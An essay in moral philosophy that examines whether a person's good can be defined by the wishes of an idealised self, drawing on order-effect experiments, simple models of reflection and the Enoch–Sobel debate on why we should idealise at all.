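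In one thought experiment, an ordinary man called Joe goes to a cafeteria that serves cake and fruit, and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. A second man, SuperReasoner, has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and he knows every published fact. Otherwise he is just like Joe. Some economists would expect SuperReasoner's choice to reveal what Joe really prefers, so that choice should not depend on how the food is displayed.

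SuperReasoner knows that the cake's position has no bearing on its value, and he knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts showed that fruit was better for someone with his concerns, he would take it. But suppose they don't settle the question. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, as Joe does, and Infante and colleagues can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by taking it. If we insisted that a rational person must rank all his options, SuperReasoner would have to construct a ranking of cake and fruit, arbitrarily if necessary, and we could hardly say that Joe had held that preference all along.

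*Permissible preference purification* (2023) identifies the target of the critique as the assumption that a person's true preferences never depend on context. The thought experiment undermines that assumption, but it doesn't show that purification always fails. *The econ within or the econ above* (2022) recounts Daniel Hausman's example of a woman who cares about her health but sometimes binges on sugar and immediately regrets it. We don't need to imagine a rational agent inside her to say that she would choose fruit if she were fully rational.

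*The econ within or the econ above* develops this into a definition. A person's purified preferences are the ones she would have if her beliefs, desires and intentions fitted together properly and were otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. This avoids the inner agent because it describes how her attitudes would be related and makes no claim about a hidden process that produces them. But the paper acknowledges that several coherent versions of a person might be equally close to her, so the definition doesn't guarantee a unique result. Hausman's example is easy because the woman's general concern for her health and her regret both count against the cake, whereas Joe has no such attitudes to break the tie.

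### Ties, incomparable options and conflict

Perhaps a theory of a person's good shouldn't always give a definite answer. Some people defend ideal-advisor theories by pointing out that a theory doesn't need to be more precise than its subject. We would distrust a theory of heaps that gave the exact number of grains needed to make one. If a person's good is similarly imprecise, an accurate theory will leave some of her options unranked.

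This is a good reply to anyone who expects an ideal self to rank every pair of options. Whether it also works for the cases above depends on why those cases lack a single answer.

Joe may like cake and fruit equally, all things considered. His ideal self would then be content with either, and it does him no harm if the display determines which one he picks. Several of Greenie's peaceful careers may also be tied. If two lives really are equally good for her, she loses nothing by tossing a coin to choose between them, though it may feel careless.

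Sometimes an ideal self can't rank two options even though they aren't tied. We can test for this by slightly improving one of them. Suppose ideal Ruth has no preference between nursing and the orchestra, and the hospital then offers another £100 a year. If the careers were tied, the extra money would make nursing better. If she still can't rank them, they weren't tied. Philosophers call such options incomparable, and a series of choices between them can leave someone worse off. Ruth might swap the better-paid nursing job for the orchestra, and later swap the orchestra for the original nursing job. She would lose £100 a year without ever accepting something she ranked below what she had. But anyone who believes in incomparable goods faces this problem, including objectivists, so it gives us no special reason to reject ideal selves.

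The comparison with baldness doesn't help when ideal selves have firm and opposed preferences. People disagree about whether a man with thinning hair is bald, but nobody who understands the word applies it to a man with a full head of hair. Greenie's ideal selves disagree even about extreme cases, since one admires the terrorist's life above all others and another finds it repulsive. If her good is whatever her ideal self wants, and both count as her ideal self, then the terrorist's life is both better and worse for her than the conservationist's.

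A defender can remove the contradiction by saying that one life is better for Greenie than another only if all her ideal selves prefer it. Where they disagree, neither life is better, and this seems to be another case of incomparability. But then a single fanatical ideal self can veto almost any comparison. It would no longer be true that Greenie would be better off as a marine biologist than as the leader of a death cult, yet most of us are more confident that she would be than we are of any theory about ideal selves.

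Marta's ideal selves also disagree, in her case about the post at the clinic. This is a much smaller problem for the theory, because nobody has a confident view about what she should do, so leaving the question open doesn't contradict anything we thought we knew. More depends on Ruth's choice. She could accept an ideal self who had no view about her career. It would be worse to learn that one ideal self was certain she should choose nursing and another was equally certain she should choose the orchestra, perhaps only because they had imagined the two careers in a different order.

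## How small changes in the definition can change the answer

If Ruth's ideal selves disagree only because they imagined the two careers in a different order, we can write the order into the definition and require ideal Ruth to imagine the hospital ward before the concert hall. Exactly one ideal self then fits the definition, and she wants Ruth to become a nurse. But nothing about Ruth made us begin with the ward. If we had begun with the concert hall, the definition would have been equally precise, and the ideal self would have wanted Ruth to join the orchestra just as firmly. Fixing the order therefore gives us a unique answer, but an unstable one, because a small change in the definition reverses it.

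Other details could cause the same trouble, which suggests a general argument against idealised-preference accounts:

1. An account that gives definite answers has to settle the details of the idealisation, such as which facts the person meets first, how vividly she pictures them and how long she reflects.
2. For many of these details, several choices are equally reasonable and differ only slightly.
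3. Slightly different choices can produce ideal selves with very different values.
4. Where they do, the account's verdict reflects the choice of details and not the person.

Even if the ideal Ruth keeps learning until she has met every fact, her final values may depend on the order in which she meets them, unlike a sum, which is the same whichever number is added first. What she learns first can affect what she notices next, whom she trusts and which arguments she finishes. Reflection is path-dependent when its result depends on the order in which a person meets facts, arguments and experiences. Improving her abilities raises the same difficulty. Intelligence isn't a single quantity, so someone has to decide whether ideal Ruth gets a better memory first or a better grasp of argument, and this may affect what she makes of everything she reads in the meantime.

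Reasonable choices also often seem to differ only slightly, since nobody could justify choosing thirty days of reflection over thirty-one. So the argument depends mainly on whether slight differences in the procedure can lead to large differences in values.

### A novel that turns altruists into egoists

Suppose a novel regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no false statements or mistakes in logic. A man who devotes much of his life to other people learns, to his dismay, that it would do the same to him. Should his ideal self read it?

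Suppose a man gives his money away, but reading a certain novel would convince him to stop. An ideal self who knows everything has presumably read the novel, so he wants the man to stop. An ideal self who has read every book except this one is still an altruist and wants the man to keep giving. The man can't settle the matter by asking whether the novel is insight or brainwashing, because the novel changes the values he would use to judge it. He now regards it as brainwashing, but if he read it he would think it had shown him a better way to live.

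We could try to exclude improper influences with a general rule, such as leaving out anything that would have worked whatever its message, like a speaker gifted enough to convince the man of any doctrine. This rule doesn't exclude the novel, which works because of its content, but it would exclude attachments that most people want to keep. Someone who loves her home town, for example, would probably have loved a different town if she had grown up there. We also can't judge the novel by whether it leads readers towards the truth about how the man should live, because on an account that grounds his good in his ideal self's wishes, there is no truth about this independent of those wishes.

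A defender can reply that the change isn't small, because a book that overturns a man's values is important even if it is a tiny part of the library. This is fair up to a point, but if we called a change large whenever it had a large effect, every definition would be stable simply because of how we used the word. A better test is whether we had any reason to prefer one version of the definition before we knew its result. The defender still has an answer by that test, because a complete library has a claim to be the right one that a library with a gap lacks. He has to accept the egoist as the man's ideal self, but he can say that he didn't choose the definition arbitrarily.

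That answer fails if we add a second novel, which regularly turns egoists into altruists and leaves altruists as they are. A complete library contains both books, so the man's ideal self reads both. He ends up an egoist if he finishes with the first novel and an altruist if he finishes with the second, and the requirement that he read everything doesn't specify an order. Letting him reread them doesn't help, because he changes his view each time and we would have to decide when he stops.

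Few real books have such power, and a reader who remembered being converted twice might come to distrust both novels. Still, the example shows that path dependence is possible even with complete information, though not how often it occurs.

### Two models of reflection

A small difference at the start of reflection may grow or fade. Two simple models illustrate both possibilities, but neither is evidence of how people reflect.

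Let *x* be the weight that Ruth gives to music, from 0 to 1, with the remaining 1 − *x* going to the care of patients. Suppose that each round of reflection strengthens whichever value is already heavier. Someone who leans towards music might notice more in its favour, spend more time with musicians and lean further. The following rule behaves like this:

*f*(*x*) = 3*x*² − 2*x*³

It turns a weight of 0.6 into 0.648 and a weight of 0.4 into 0.352. Weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 stay the same.

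In the other model, each round moves Ruth halfway towards a weight of 0.6, whichever side she starts on:

*g*(*x*) = 0.5*x* + 0.3

Suppose ideal Ruth starts out evenly balanced, and the scene she pictures first moves her by only 0.01. Her weight for music is then 0.49 if she starts with the ward and 0.51 if she starts with the concert hall.

| Rounds of reflection | *f*, ward first | *f*, concert hall first | *g*, ward first | *g*, concert hall first |
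|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.490 | 0.510 |
| 3 | 0.466 | 0.534 | 0.586 | 0.589 |
| 6 | 0.388 | 0.612 | 0.598 | 0.599 |
| 9 | 0.168 | 0.832 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 12 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

Under *f*, the gap between the two Ruths grows by about half in each of the early rounds. After twelve rounds, one cares almost only about patients and the other almost only about music. Under *g*, they soon become indistinguishable, and a Ruth who started at 0 or 1 would end up like them.

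Even *f* doesn't make everyone's ideal self unstable. If Ruth had started at 0.30 or 0.32, both versions would have ended near 0, because neither start is close to the tipping point at 0.5. A person with settled priorities could therefore have a stable ideal self even if reflection exaggerates her leanings, but she is also less likely to need to consult it. Ruth asks what the person she wishes she were would choose because she is torn, which in this model means she starts near the tipping point.

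The models also have opposite implications for how long an ideal self should reflect. Under *g*, more reflection is safer because every round reduces the effect of the starting point. Under *f*, it is riskier, since three rounds produce two moderate women with slightly different priorities, but twelve produce two fanatics.

Mathematicians call a rule like *g* a contraction if, for some number *c* less than 1, each step reduces the distance between any two points to at most *c* times what it was. For *g*, *c* is 0.5, so ten steps reduce any distance to about a thousandth of its original size. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that repeating a contraction leads to the same point from every start, provided that the space of possible positions has no gaps in it. If reflection were a contraction, each step would bring different versions of a person closer together, and the process would have exactly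 one end point.

Contraction also limits the effect of small changes to the procedure itself. Suppose another rule never differs from *g* by more than δ in a single step. If the two processes are a distance *D* apart, then after the next step they are at most 0.5*D* + δ apart, and in the long run the gap can't exceed 2δ. For example, replacing 0.3 with 0.31 in the formula moves the final weight only from 0.6 to 0.62. For other contractions the maximum long-run gap is δ/(1 − *c*), which is much larger than δ when *c* is close to 1. If *c* is 0.99, a change of 0.01 in each step could move the result across the whole scale.

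But this kind of stability can be worthless. *g* leads everyone to 0.6, including people who have never cared about music, so the answer comes entirely from the rule. A course of indoctrination that made all its graduates think alike would be a contraction too. To describe Ruth's own ideal, the result has to depend on something about her that reflection doesn't alter. We could suppose that 0.6 measures how deeply music moves her, and use a different number for someone else. Different versions of Ruth would then converge with each other but not with other people. This would be an attractive picture of an ideal self if people had such steady features and reflection drew them towards those features.

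### How much a small difference can cost

Sometimes a small change in the definition changes what the ideal self would choose but does very little harm. When the change in values is small, we can prove a limit on the harm.

Suppose two versions of a definition produce ideal selves who score every option from 0 to 100, and their scores for the same option never differ by more than ε. Call the two sets of scores *u* and *v*. Option *a* scores highest on *u*, and option *b* scores highest on *v*. If Ruth chooses *a*, how many points does she lose on *v*?

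The scores differ by at most ε, so *v*(*b*) is at most *u*(*b*) + ε, and *v*(*a*) is at least *u*(*a*) − ε. Subtracting gives

*v*(*b*) − *v*(*a*) ≤ *u*(*b*) − *u*(*a*) + 2ε ≤ 2ε.

The last step holds because *a* is best according to *u*, so *u*(*b*) − *u*(*a*) can't be greater than zero.

For example, let ε be 3. One ideal self gives nursing and the orchestra 70 each and picks nursing. The other gives nursing 67 and the orchestra 73. If Ruth becomes a nurse, she loses 6 points by the second set of scores, which is the most she could lose. The proof assumes that both sets of scores use the same scale, but possible selves can't always be compared that way. When they can, small changes in values can reverse a choice only if the options are nearly tied, and then it doesn't matter much which option she takes.

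Small changes in the definition become a problem when they cause large changes in values. Combining the proof with the first model shows how this can happen. Let an ideal self's score for the orchestra be 100*x*, and her score for nursing 100(1 − *x*). Before they reflect, the Ruth who pictured the ward first gives nursing 51 points and the orchestra 49, and the other Ruth's scores are reversed. Either would lose only 2 points by taking the other's advice. After twelve rounds of *f*, each strongly prefers her own option and would lose nearly 100 points by taking the other's advice.

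On an idealised-preference account, the wishes of Ruth's ideal self determine what is good for her, so joining the orchestra would be the best thing she could do on one wording of the definition and a disaster on the other. A defender might find this harmless because the actual Ruth was almost indifferent and could happily follow either ideal self. But the defender is then judging the careers by the actual Ruth's values and no longer using her ideal self as the standard.

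### Order effects among philosophers

Nobody has observed ideal reflection, but psychologists and philosophers have tested whether order affects people's current moral judgments. Professional philosophers are an interesting group to test because they have more practice than most people in thinking carefully about hypothetical cases.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups moral dilemmas in varying order. In one pair, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, a bystander can divert it to a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, she can stop it only by pushing a hiker into its path. Among philosophers who saw a Push-type case first, 73% rated the two acts as morally equivalent, compared with 54% of those who saw Switch first. Order effects were about the same size in the other groups.

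The researchers then asked about the doctrine of double effect, on which it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Of the philosophers who had seen Push first, 46% endorsed it, compared with 62% of those who had seen Switch first. In a reply to critics, Schwitzgebel (2015) suggests that the philosophers were adjusting their principles to fit judgments that the order had influenced. This would matter more for an ideal self than the ratings do, because someone who adopts a principle to fit one judgment may apply it to many other cases, and a small initial difference could then grow, as it does under *f*.

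In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) repeated the test with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked a randomly chosen half to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine different versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent about twice as long on the boxcar cases as the others did. Their median time on the first case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for the others.

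The order effect was still there. Among all participants who saw Push and Switch, 45% rated them equally bad or good if Push came first, but only 24% did if Switch came first. On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), the average rating for Switch was 3.2 when people saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second, which moved it from the good side of the scale to the bad side. Extra reflection made people less likely to rate the two cases equally, but it didn't reduce the effect of order. The researchers also didn't find smaller effects among philosophers who claimed expertise or said they already had a stable opinion, though these groups were smaller and the comparisons less precise.

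Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between saving some of the people threatened by a disaster for certain and taking a gamble that might save all of them or none. Among philosophers, 79% of those who first saw the outcomes described as deaths preferred the gamble, compared with only 32% of those who first saw the same outcomes described as lives saved. An account that gives the ideal self the facts without specifying how they are worded may therefore leave out something important.

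But the effect on principles, the one most like *f*, did not reappear. In the 2015 study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first, and 62% did after seeing Push or a similar case first. The difference is negligible and in the opposite direction from the one in 2012. Only 66 philosophers who didn't know the earlier research took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few for a fair comparison. So there is much better evidence that order affects verdicts on particular cases than that it affects the principles people draw from them. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, says that later work has confirmed the findings about verdicts.

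Critics have questioned whether these effects are irrational. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood point out that someone may learn something from the first case that bears on the second. Schwitzgebel replies that an expert is unlikely to learn much from a dilemma she already knows well. Regina Rini finds it strange that experts would need to make up their minds at all. Peter Singer, for example, wouldn't need to work out whether it is consistent to save a drowning child and give nothing to the distant poor, because he has been answering that question for decades. Rini suspects that the philosophers who were swayed had no settled view. The 2015 study counts against this, since philosophers who reported stable opinions were swayed too, but she doubts that a questionnaire is a good way to find out whose opinions are stable.

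We also can't tell from group percentages how many people are affected by order. Schwitzgebel estimates the typical shift at 10 to 20%, and agrees that most of the philosophers may not have been affected at all. Given these results, order might strongly affect some people's ideal selves and barely affect others'.

### Cases in court and judgments a week apart

In the boxcar cases, people's judgment of the second case usually moves closer to their judgment of the first, but order can also push judgments apart. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports five studies in which 1,023 people decided pairs of life-or-death legal cases. In the first study, a hospital patient wanted to die because of his illness and to donate his organs. Participants ruled on his application to end his life lawfully in the hospital, where his organs would stay in good condition. When the patient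 had multiple sclerosis, 61 of 98 participants granted the application if they saw his case first, but only 39 of 101 did if they had already considered a patient with depression, whose application most people refused.

Another pair of cases concerned starving sailors in a lifeboat. In the captain case, they draw lots, the captain loses, and the other two kill and eat him. In the apprentice case, the captain and mate kill the apprentice while he sleeps. When participants in the third study judged the apprentice case alone, 72 of 102 found the killers guilty. Among those who judged it after the more sympathetic captain case, 90 of 98 did.

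Perhaps the captain case made people realise that the sailors could have drawn lots. To test this, the researchers gave another group the apprentice case with a statement by the prosecutor making that point. In this group, 75 out of 100 voted guilty, hardly more than when nobody mentioned lots. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* acknowledges that a more forceful statement might have had a larger effect. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that full information will make order irrelevant, because people who were told the relevant fact judged differently from people who had met it in a case they had to decide.

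The order of the cases affected some judgments more than others. Participants judged the captain case much the same whether it came first or second, and in the organ donation cases order mattered more for multiple sclerosis than for depression. If order also affects some of people's judgments about their own lives more than others, an ideal self might have stable wishes about some matters and unstable ones about others.

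The order in which courts hear cases can permanently affect the law. Under the doctrine of precedent, later courts follow earlier decisions even if they would have decided otherwise, so an arbitrary influence on the first case can shape a whole area of law. An ideal self who treated her early conclusions as binding would run the same risk. She could reduce it by reconsidering them, but then the definition would have to specify how often.

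A definition must also specify whether the ideal self considers her options separately or together. *Moral preference reversals* describes six studies in which 719 participants judged dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. Participants rated killing someone directly to save many people as worse than killing someone indirectly to save a few when they judged the acts separately, but the ranking reversed when they judged them together. Campbell's judge, who compares lives in pairs, might also rank them differently from a judge who scored each life separately.

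People's judgments also change when the order stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart and in the same order. On average, 49% of the ratings for a dilemma changed, and 14% crossed the neutral point. Some of this may be measurement error. Participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about the dilemmas accounted for only about 17% of the changed ratings. In a third round a week later, people who had already changed a rating were more likely to change it again, which suggests that many were wavering rather than persuaded by an argument.

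Wavering is different from the growing divergence in the first model. If a week of ordinary life worked like *f*, ratings should tend to move away from the neutral point. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that 45% of the changed ratings that stayed on the same side of the neutral point had become more extreme, about what we would expect by chance. This is weak evidence against *f*, since fewer than half of the participants reported thinking about or discussing the dilemmas between sessions.

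### Whether longer reflection would help

An ideal self could notice that the order of two cases affects her judgments and still not know which judgment to keep. Defenders of ideal selves can say that idealisation removes such mistakes, because she would consider both cases in both orders, notice the difference and correct it. But she could correct it in several ways. Suppose she rates Switch at 3 when she sees it first and at 4 when she has just thought about Push. She might trust her fresh reaction, decide that Push drew her attention to something she had missed, or settle on 3.5. Savage was in a similar position when he found that his choices between gambles were inconsistent and could have revised either of them.

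If she stopped reflecting there, it would hardly matter which rating she kept. The ratings differ by at most one point on a seven-point scale, and the proof about small differences in values shows that her possible loss is limited. The choice matters if she draws a principle from the rating and then uses that principle to decide what to read and whom to believe.

To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to follow people for much longer than the few minutes it takes to finish a questionnaire. They could take people with similar values, give them the same material in different orders, let them think and argue about it for several months, and see whether the groups were further apart at the end than after the first week. A widening gap would support the sensitivity objection, and a narrowing one would support the hope that careful reflection corrects for accidents such as the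 order of the material. Horne and Livengood doubt that a single pair of dilemmas has any lasting effect on philosophers' beliefs. Schwitzgebel agrees, but says that opinions are still unstable if they change from one occasion to the next. That is a serious worry about a decision Ruth has to make this afternoon. It may be less serious for an ideal self, who can return to the question many times, because some of these influences may cancel out.

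The effects of order are less likely to cancel out if the ideal self learns by trying each career and not just by imagining it. A year on the wards would give Ruth friends, skills and a reputation as well as information, and each would be a further reason to stay. A year with the orchestra would do the same for music. The order in which she tries the two careers may therefore have a larger effect than any other detail in her definition, and it is hard to see what fact about the actual Ruth could settle which should come first.

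## What could justify one idealisation over another

If no fact about Ruth settles whether her ideal self should try nursing or music first, an account that grounds her good in her ideal self's wishes can't defend one order as a better way of finding out how she should live, because it denies that there is any fact about what is good for her apart from those wishes. We often defend procedures in this way when there is an independent fact to find out. A historian dating a battle trusts a soldier's letter from that week over his memoirs, because the battle happened on a particular day and the soldier is less likely to have got it wrong at the time.

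### Enoch's challenge

David Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argued that such accounts have no good reason to idealise at all. His analogy of the watch belongs to an argument that goes roughly as follows:

1. An account that favours a person's idealised wishes over her actual ones needs a reason for doing so.
2. The natural reason is that better conditions make a judge more likely to get an independent fact right.
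3. Accounts that ground a person's good in her wishes deny that there is an independent fact about it.
4. So they can't give the natural reason.
5. No other available reason suits these accounts, and the concerns behind them favour actual wishes.
6. So the idealisation is ad hoc.

To support the fifth premise, Enoch considers several other reasons for idealising. One is that idealised-preference accounts give much more believable verdicts than an account on which whatever you want is good for you. He grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that we could in principle construct many theories that fit our verdicts, so fitting them isn't enough to recommend a theory. David Lewis suggested another reason, that idealising matches the way people reflect, since someone who isn't sure whether a thing would be good for her tries to imagine it more fully. Enoch thinks people do this because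 they believe, rightly or wrongly, that imagination helps them detect a value that is already there.

A philosopher could instead admit that people ordinarily think of value as independent of their wishes, say that this is a mistake, and offer idealised wishes as the best replacement for the ordinary idea. Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't refute this revisionary view. Sobel points out that the concession matters because many well-known defenders of idealisation, including Brandt and Railton, presented their accounts in this spirit.

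Marko Jurjako, in *Normative Reasons*, supports a revisionary reply with a comparison to colour. Suppose that being red is just a matter of looking red to people. We can still specify normal eyesight and daylight, without counting how a tomato looks to everyone in every light. So a fact can depend on our responses without depending on all of them. It is less clear, though, what would play the part of daylight for Ruth. If another society classified colours by candlelight, that would be a harmless difference in convention, but Ruth would hardly accept a convention as the reason she should give up the cello.

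Sobel's main reply is that Enoch has overlooked the best reason for idealising, which is that full information makes a person's desires respond to her options as they are. A woman might long to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. In Sobel's view, she wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, so her desire isn't really for the marriage she would get. The idealising procedure does track independent facts, but these are facts about what the options would be like, not about how good they are.

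Sobel's ice-cream test works the same way. The people running it can justify every step without knowing which flavour will win. For example, they might vary the order of the flavours in case toothpaste spoils the taste of the first one. Sobel adds that nobody who wanted to rig an account to give the right verdicts would choose the wishes of a fully informed self, since critics complain that we can hardly tell what such a self would want.

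This is a good reason to give the ideal self information and experience, but it doesn't settle the order in which to give them. Toothpaste gives the taster a false impression of the ice cream, whereas Ruth might form an accurate impression of both careers in either order and still end up with different wishes depending on the order. Sobel also accepts that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it can't give the person an accurate forecast of her options. His own objections to living many lives are reasons to doubt that full information can always provide such a forecast.

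Enoch also claims that the concerns behind these accounts favour actual wishes. Railton wanted a person's good to suit her and not be alien to her, and Enoch takes this to be about the actual person. Sobel replies that people don't find something alien just because they don't yet want it. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and parents tell children to try a new food because they might like it. If we gave authority to every actual desire, we would also give it to desires that are already alien to the person because she disowns them, such as the unwilling addict's craving.

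Donald Hubin takes a middle position by counting only what a person actually wants for its own sake. If she gets what she thought she wanted and is disappointed, this suggests she never wanted it for its own sake. On this view, information only helps her find the means to ends she already has. Enoch replies that Hubin also needs a reason for counting some desires and not others.

The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks that critics and defenders have both overlooked the very different roles idealisation can play in a theory of this kind. He argues that the central idea of subjectivism requires idealised attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose. Hubin's disappointed person helps show how these roles can differ, because her experience might reveal an attitude she had all along or give her a new one. If it reveals an old attitude, Enoch's demand is easier to meet, because the authority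 still belongs to the actual person. But Ruth consults an ideal self because her present attitudes seem to leave her question open, so she may need an ideal self that goes beyond them.

Enoch's reply to Sobel, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, again criticises theories that privilege some of our responses over others. On Sobel's answer, an accurate desire may be a better desire, as a sharp photograph is a better photograph, but we need a further argument to show that accurate desires determine what is good for someone. A subjectivist can say that accurate desires are still the person's own, minus some errors she would want to remove. That is convincing for the woman and her sweetheart, but less so for changes that don't correct an error. Enoch and Sobel both rely on the idea that a person's good mustn't be alien to her, and a more recent challenge holds that nobody has stated this idea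 in a way that supports subjectivism.

### What the facts can settle

Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* examines the view that something is valuable for a person if and only if, *and because*, she would favour it after some idealisation procedure. On this view, her idealised attitudes make the thing valuable and are not just evidence that it is. Carlsmith asks what could make one procedure the right one, and considers facts about the world, the person's actual attitudes, and the attitudes she would have after idealisation.

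The question would be easy to answer for Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers gave it the single aim of making paper clips and stored that aim in one place. We could make Clippy more intelligent and check that its aim hadn't changed. But we wouldn't need an ideal Clippy, because we could read the aim directly. Carlsmith assumes that people don't store their values like this. If Ruth's values are whatever the idealisation procedure produces, we can't test a procedure by whether it preserves them.

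Full information is the strongest candidate for an improvement justified by the facts themselves, partly because it prevents mistakes about means. Williams's man who mistakes petrol for gin, for example, can correct his plan without changing what he cares about. Carlsmith suspects that idealisation owes some of its appeal to cases like this, but its defenders also want it to make a conflicted person consistent, which is much harder.

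Full information also provides a natural place to stop. If there are no independent facts about value, someone who knows everything can't put off a decision in the hope of learning something that would help. This makes full information less arbitrary than thirty days of reflection. But if what Ruth already knows about hospitals and orchestras can't settle how much each should matter to her, it is hard to see how the remaining facts could.

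Suppose a widow has decided never to find out whether her husband was faithful. If we tell her ideal self the truth, we override her considered wish and owe her a reason for doing so. Sobel could say that her love may rest on a false picture of the marriage. She might answer that she doesn't mind if it does.

Experience can also change what a person values. Imagine a machine that produces bliss, and that people who spend time in it often come to think nothing is better. It affects their brains in the same way as travel, good food or romantic love, but more strongly. Someone who has never used the machine doesn't know what it is like, so Sobel's reason for giving experience to the ideal self seems to apply. Yet she now cares about many things besides pleasure, and might come out caring about little else. Like the novel that turns altruists into egoists, the machine changes the values she would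 use to judge it. We couldn't settle whether to call the change insight or addiction by learning more about her brain.

Empathy and calm are harder to justify adding to an ideal self than information is. If empathy means knowing accurately what other people feel, full information already includes it, and a torturer may have it. If it means caring about what they feel, it is a value, and adding it favours people who care over people who don't. Calm helps ordinary people because anger makes them overlook things, but an ideal self with full information overlooks nothing, so making her calm can only change how she responds to what she knows. Watson defined a person's values by what she would say in a cool moment, but a musician might ask why that moment should count for more than the hour after a great concert.

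Coherence is a better candidate. A woman who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each exchange and end up with what she had at the start, but less money. She can recognise this as a failure by her own standards. Still, coherence doesn't determine which preference she should change, and Savage could have made his choices between gambles consistent in two ways. It also isn't obvious that coherence should always take priority. If Ruth could become fully consistent only by no longer caring about most of the things she loves, she might reasonably decide to live with some inconsistency.

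Many philosophers describe moral reflection as a search for reflective equilibrium, in which a person's judgments about particular cases fit her general principles. This search needs rules, such as how many firm judgments she should give up for a simpler principle. One suggestion is to strike the same balance that works in physics or mathematics, where we can check the results. But if simplicity is a good guide in physics, this is because the truth there is often simple. Someone who denies that there are independent truths about value can't give the same reason for preferring simple principles in ethics.

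### What the person's own attitudes can settle

Perhaps Ruth's own attitudes can justify choosing calm over passion if the facts don't. On this proposal, her ideal self should be calm if she trusts her calm judgment, and empathetic if she admires empathy. This fits the idea that a standard for Ruth should come from Ruth, and "the person I wish I were" already appeals to her attitudes.

But Ruth may be as torn about how to decide as she is about what to choose. She trusts both what she thinks on a quiet morning and what she feels at a concert. Telling her to reflect on these in the best way is no more help than telling a committee that disagrees about voting rules to vote on them by the best rule.

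A defender could justify one idealisation of Ruth if it only carried through to the end a method she already follows, even one she can't state. No doubt there is a fact about what she would do in any fully described situation, but she might reflect differently after a bad night or after having read a different book. The defender would have to decide which of these differences belong to her method and which are accidents, and Ruth's own answer to that question might also vary with her circumstances.

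Relying on Ruth's actual attitudes also makes some of them infallible. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, objects to the view that an act is wrong for you just because you disapprove of it. If that were so, you could never be mistaken, and there would be no point in reflecting. If Ruth's attitudes determine only the procedure, she can still be wrong about which career to choose, because she can be wrong about what her ideal self would want, but she can't be wrong about which procedure should decide it.

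People seem to make mistakes about procedures for reflection. One man might want his ideal self to close every question after a day's thought, and another might be happy to let his ideal self stare at any hypnotic pattern put in front of it. We want to say that they would choose differently if they thought about it more. People also criticise procedures by their results. If Ruth learned that her favourite way of reflecting would make her stop loving her sister, she could take that as a reason to distrust it. An account that always gives priority to her attitudes about procedures doesn't allow for this. It also has to explain why those attitudes outrank her love for her sister, just as it would if it gave priority to second-order desires.

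### Procedures that approve of themselves

Perhaps the right procedure is the one that Ruth would choose if she were ideal. But we would have to idealise her before we could ask her, and we don't yet know how. To escape the circle, we could look for a self-ratifying procedure, one that the person it produces would endorse. Suppose Ruth could reflect in any of these ways:

| How Ruth reflects | What she comes to want | Why she endorses the method |
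|---|---|---|
| Only when she is calm | To become a nurse | She now thinks strong feelings distort judgment |
| Only when something has deeply moved her | To join the orchestra | She now thinks calm people miss what matters |
| Under hypnosis by a paper-clip manufacturer | To make paper clips | She now thinks hypnosis freed her from trivial concerns |

All three procedures pass the test, and each of the resulting women would reject the other two procedures. A person who has come to value something will usually approve of whatever led her to value it, so brainwashing can pass as easily as careful thought, especially if it also teaches her to approve of brainwashing.

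The self-ratification test does exclude some procedures. If hypnosis left Ruth with a horror of hypnosis, she would think her values were the result of a trick, and we would have a good reason not to treat her as the standard. So self-ratification may be a sensible requirement, but it gives us no reason to prefer one procedure that meets it over another.

We could also require the actual Ruth to approve of the procedure. This is a clear improvement, because she would refuse the hypnosis. But then her actual attitudes determine which procedure counts, and they are infallible again. She also still trusts both calm and passion, so this requirement doesn't settle the choice between nursing and music.

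### Wishing again

A self-ratifying procedure produces someone who approves of that procedure. We can also ask whether the person Ruth wishes she were is content with who she is. If she isn't, she wishes she were someone else, and we can ask the same question about that person.

Let *W*(*x*) be the person that *x* wishes she were, assuming for now that there is exactly one. Starting with Ruth, we get *W*(Ruth), then *W*(*W*(Ruth)), and so on. The sequence stops changing if it reaches a fixed point, which is a person *p* who wishes to be exactly as she is, so that *W*(*p*) = *p*. For example, Ruth might wish she cared less about applause, the woman who cares less might wish she were more patient, and the patient woman might be content.

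The process can also cycle. A spontaneous man who is always late and in debt wishes he were disciplined, but the disciplined man he wishes he were plans his weekends a month ahead and wishes he were spontaneous. Asking again only leads back to the first man.

Or the process may never settle. Someone might always wish she had read one more book than she has, so that each person she wishes to be would wish to have read one more still. This requires infinitely many possible people. If there are only *n* candidates, after at most *n* wishes we reach someone we have already reached, and the process then either stays with one person or repeats a cycle.

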